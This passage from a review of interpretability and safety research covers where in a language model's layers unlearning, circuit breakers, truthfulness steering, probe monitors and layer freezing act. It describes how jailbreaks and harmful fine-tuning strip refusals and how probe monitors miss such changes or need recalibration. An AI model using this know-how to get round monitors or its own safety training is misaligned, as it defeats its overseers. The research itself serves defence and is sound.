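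They also report that linear probes recovered little of the hazardous knowledge from any layer, but this is weaker evidence of removal than it appears. Unlearning doesn't change the activations below layer l − 2, so it can't explain a probe's failure there. Above layer l, the probe reads activations that the later layers computed from scrambled input, which doesn't show what those layers could compute from normal input.

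### A layer effect that was partly a matter of scale

Dang and colleagues repeated the search on Zephyr-7B with c fixed at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed at layers 11 to 31. They attributed the difference to the length of the residual stream vectors, which grows with depth. In the early layers, the vectors for hazardous text were shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them toward the target. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and hardly changed. The pattern could also suggest that hazardous knowledge sits in the early layers, but vector length is a simpler explanation.

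An invented example suggests why. Suppose the stream's vector is perpendicular to u, and the MLPs simply add the target to it:

| Length of the stream's vector | Length of the target | Cosine between the result and u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.5 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.98 |

If the target vector is long, the MLPs only need to add the same vector for every passage, but if it is short, they also have to cancel what the residual stream already contains, which differs between passages.

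Dang and colleagues therefore set the target's length to five times that of the original vector, which made unlearning work at most layers. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, accuracy was 15.6% lower on the biology questions and 9.6% lower on the cybersecurity questions than with ordinary RMU. When a sweep over layers uses a fixed strength, the effective strength varies along with the location, so the best layer may be best only because that strength suits it. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) searched layers 3 to 17 of Llama 3 8B and selected layer 3. Most combinations of settings in that search either left the model unaffected or badly damaged it.

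### Rerouting harmful responses

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended the idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful behaviour. Instead of aiming at a random vector, their method, representation rerouting, makes the activations during a harmful response perpendicular to what they were:

loss = a · max(0, cos(h_original(x), h(x))) + b · ‖h(y) − h_original(y)‖

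where x is a harmful response and y is other text. Once the cosine reaches zero, the first term stops pushing. Over the course of training, a falls by half and b rises from zero until they are equal, so the training concentrates first on disrupting harmful responses and then increasingly on preserving everything else.

The paper applies this loss at layers 10 and 20 of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which each have 32 layers, and trains small adapters in layers 0 to 20. For a model that also takes images, it applies the loss at layer 16 and trains adapters in layers 14 to 16. The settings were tuned by testing the models against known jailbreaks, and the paper doesn't compare these layers with others.

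Circuit breakers reduced the share of harmful requests that models complied with from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama, averaged over ten test settings, nine of them jailbreaks. The average score on six general benchmarks stayed the same for Mistral and fell by half a point for Llama, although both models lost about two points on one of the six, HellaSwag. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary requests also rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later argued that the method's robustness may be overestimated.

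Zou and colleagues also compared the activations of the original and the rerouted Llama during a harmful response. The activations differed sharply from layer 10 onward and hardly at all at layer 5. This confirms that training had the effect at layer 10 that the loss was designed to produce, but it doesn't show that harmful responses originate there.

### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

Testing whether the choice of location matters requires making the same intervention elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025) did this for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They started with inference-time intervention, an established way to steer a model toward true answers, and applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

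The method has three steps:

1. It trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
2. For each of these heads, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average on true ones. It scales this difference by how much the head's output varies in that direction, which gives a steering vector θ_h.
3. While the model writes an answer, it adds these vectors to the heads' outputs, which changes the residual stream by α · Σ_h W_h · θ_h. Here W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream, and α is the strength.

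Wang and Veitch multiplied the truthfulness of the answers by their informativeness, since a model that always declined to answer would never say anything false. They then repeated the last two steps with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering at the heads chosen by probes did much better than steering at random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

This evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness is weaker than it seems, because the steering vectors come from the same activations as the probes. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, and steering with it will fail even if some other vector would work.

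Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They paired each true answer y⁺ with a false one y⁻ and minimized

Σ [ log(P_new(y⁺) / P_old(y⁺)) − log(P_new(y⁻) / P_old(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ) ]²

With τ = 0.5, for example, the last term is 1. The loss is then lowest when the odds of the true answer against the false one have risen by a factor of e, about 2.7, so training has no reason to push further and distort the model's other behaviour. The edit itself adds the following to the stream:

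(a · o) · Σ_h W_h · b_h

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and the vectors a and b_h are learned in training. Wang and Veitch confined an edit to certain heads by fixing b_h at zero for the rest. They also fine-tuned the attention output matrices in every layer without this restriction, as a benchmark for the best possible result.

| Heads edited | Usual steering vectors | Optimized edits |
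| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 chosen by probes | Clear improvement | About as good as fine-tuning all heads |
| 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the chosen heads |
| 1 random head | Not tested | 5 of 24 heads as good as fine-tuning all heads |

None of the five successful single heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 heads are typical, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well on their own, though with such a small sample the number could be from about 95 to 415.

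Each single-head edit writes through one head, but its strength is set by the factor a · o, which depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit can use information that the chosen head doesn't carry. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one fairly old model. The heads chosen by probes still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. They may therefore have some special role, but not in controlling what the model writes.

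### Why successful steering doesn't prove location

The residual stream makes this result less surprising. Each head in Alpaca-7B can write to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream. If the later layers respond to some vector in that subspace by producing a truthful answer, an edit at that head will succeed, whatever the head did before. Success therefore shows that the later layers are sensitive to the vector, but not that the unedited head normally writes it.

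The strength of the evidence depends on how often an edit succeeds in the wrong place. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 heads encoded truthfulness, and each was equally likely to be that head. An edit at the right head would succeed with probability at most 1, and an edit at a wrong head with probability about 5/24. One success would multiply the odds that the edited head was the right one by at most 4.8, raising the probability from 0.1% to at most about 0.5%. With sets of 16 heads, random choices succeed so often that a success is almost no evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

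Wang and Veitch suggest that the strongest standard for localization would be to show that a location is unique, or at least necessary. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require this, because otherwise the model's behaviour could change while those heads stayed the same. Necessity is hard to test because other components may compensate for a missing one. But comparing a location with random ones is easy, and a localization claim that fails this test has little remaining support.

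### Comparing layers for steering

To steer a model, engineers need to find a layer that works, but they don't need to prove where a computation is located. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to choose the layer: trying every layer for each behaviour, ranking the layers once, or training a classifier to predict the best layer for each input.

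Trying every layer takes a lot of compute, so *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tested a shortcut. The experimenters steered at the layer where examples with and without the behaviour were furthest apart, measured by d′, the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. On open-ended answers, how well this worked depended on how they built the steering vector. With vectors taken from the last token only, the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 33% of the improvement available at the best layer, and in one case it brought no improvement. The shortcut was more reliable with vectors built from the prompt or averaged over many tokens. The layer where a behaviour is easiest to detect can therefore be a useful guide to where steering works, but only for some ways of building the vector.

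*Selective Steering* (2026) found that steering the layers chosen by its selection rule had two to eight times the effect of steering a random half, the first half or the second half of the layers. This supports the rule for engineers who use the same kind of steering vector. Like the first part of Wang and Veitch's experiment, it does not show whether optimized vectors would have worked at the other layers.

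Even for a single behaviour, the best layer to steer can depend on how the effect is measured. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), a study of preferences between earlier and later rewards, steering at layer 48 had the largest effect on the probabilities of the two options, by a small margin, but steering at layer 44 changed the model's choices most.

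The best layer for steering can also differ from the layer where researchers found the direction. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took features from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and got better results by adding them at layer 33. The paper suggests that intervening earlier gives later layers more opportunity to process the change and possibly correct it. The researchers wanted to study this correction, so layer 33 may be a poor choice for someone who wants the steering to last. They also acknowledge that they picked the layer after seeing the results.

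Safety fine-tuning seems to work with a wide choice of layers. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) restricted the training of Gemma 2 2B to directions that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into interpretable features, had linked to safety. These features hardly separated safe from unsafe examples in the first few layers, but separated them almost completely in layers 15 to 23. Although the separation was much weaker at layer 5 than at layer 20, 95.4% of responses were safe after training with directions from layer 5, the same as with layer 15 and close to the 96.2% with layer 20. Combining layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 gave 96.8%, but using all 26 layers gave only 92.4%, a drop the paper attributes to noise from layers without safety-relevant information.

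### Layers for monitors

Monitoring is easier because information stays readable in the residual stream long after a layer writes it. Zou and colleagues trained probes to recognize harmful responses from activations at layer 16 of Mistral and at the last layer of Llama 3. If the probe flagged any token, the system stopped and refused instead. They set the probes' thresholds so that ordinary requests triggered about as many refusals as in the rerouted models. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across five test settings.

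| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Representation rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The probes performed fairly close to as well as rerouting, and they left the model unchanged. However, Zou and colleagues note that the attackers in these tests didn't know about the probes. Llama's last layer was good enough for the probes to read, though it would be a poor place for most other interventions.

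Some monitors screen training data instead of responses. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranked examples by how likely they were to erode a model's safety during fine-tuning. It compared rankings based on each layer of Llama 3 from the 11th to the 31st, and the ranking from the 13th layer identified the damaging examples best. The choice of layer can therefore matter for a monitor, at least when it has to find subtle signs of risk in data that looks harmless.

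Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to harmful requests without affecting a probe's ability to detect them. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a request was harmful and another to predict whether the model would refuse it. After fine-tuning, the first probe still reached an accuracy of 0.98, but the second did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. The models still recognized harmful requests but no longer refused them, so a monitor for harmful requests would have kept working but given no warning of this change.

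*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on six safe models and applied them unchanged after fine-tuning had removed the models' refusals. The probes still usually ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. But fine-tuning had shifted all the scores, so the original thresholds often failed, and accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of 72 tests. A monitor therefore needs recalibration whenever the model changes. Resetting the thresholds using only harmless prompts doesn't always help, since accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97%.

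Part of what these probes detect has little to do with safety training. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846. Probes on base models without safety training reached 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. This information is useful for monitoring, but a layer where harmful and harmless requests look different isn't necessarily one that makes the model refuse.

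### Freezing the "safety layers"

In a paper first published in 2024, Shen Li and colleagues claimed that aligned models contain "safety layers", a contiguous band in the middle of the network that recognizes malicious requests. They place it at layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and 6 to 14 of Llama 2 7B, for example. They proposed freezing these layers during later fine-tuning, and found that this largely preserved refusals that ordinary fine-tuning would have destroyed.

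Locating the band of safety layers takes two stages. The first compares activations at each layer to find a gap between how similar two harmless requests are and how similar a harmless request is to a harmful one. The second multiplies the weights of candidate layers by a constant and counts how often the model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Strengthening a safety layer should increase these refusals, while strengthening an unrelated layer should reduce them by diluting the safety layers' effect.

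*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) repeated both stages. The first gave consistent results across datasets, but the researchers couldn't reproduce the second stage's results. This seriously weakens the claim because only the second stage intervenes on the model. The first measures what can be read from the model, and the probes on base models suggest that much of that information would be there without safety training.

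Other interventions do find differences between layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied MLP weights from safe models into their unaligned counterparts, and copying layers 8 to 11 consistently restored more refusals than copying any other single block. However, adding further blocks from the safe model sometimes reduced refusals. *SLDR* (2026) likewise reports that strengthening a layer can make a model refuse more or less, depending on the layer. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons consistently crucial for handling harmful requests and found most of them in attention layers rather than MLPs. This is compatible with the MLP-copying result, because copied MLPs can be enough to restore some refusals even if refusing normally depends on attention as well.

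Lee and colleagues tested whether freezing chosen layers protects a model. In each comparison, they also froze the same number of layers elsewhere as a control, because freezing any large part of a model might limit the damage by leaving less to change. They froze the published bands of layers in four models. In six others, they froze every layer up to the depth at which restoring the original activations brought refusals back.

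The position of the frozen layers did matter when the fine-tuning data contained only a few examples, all of them harmful. On the four models tested this way, freezing the measured layers preserved more refusals on average than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. A separate test on Llama 3.1 8B mixed harmful examples into ordinary data. With 5% harmful examples, the model with frozen layers still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, compared with 92–96% before fine-tuning, and it still learned its new task. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data could therefore freeze layers to protect against accidental contamination.

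With more harmful examples, the protection failed on all ten models, and the published bands did no better than the control. In the six models with measured layers, the depth where restoring the original activations brought back refusals had moved above the frozen layers. The original measurement may have been correct for the first fine-tuning run, but it didn't show which layers would change once the first ones were frozen. This is a more serious version of the problem that Chen and colleagues found with circuits that move during training.

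Freezing layers outside the published band can also protect a model's refusals. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ten examples that tend to erode its refusals. Jailbreaks succeeded 99.80% of the time without freezing, 79.61% with the bottom three layers frozen, and 1.15% with the bottom six frozen, although all six lie below the band at layers 6 to 14. The data and tests differ from those of Lee and colleagues, and there were only ten examples, so this isn't evidence that freezing the bottom layers would protect refusals any better against more harmful data.

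Freezing layers keeps their weights fixed, but fine-tuning can still change how the model uses them by changing the other layers. Freezing every layer would prevent this, but it would also make fine-tuning impossible.
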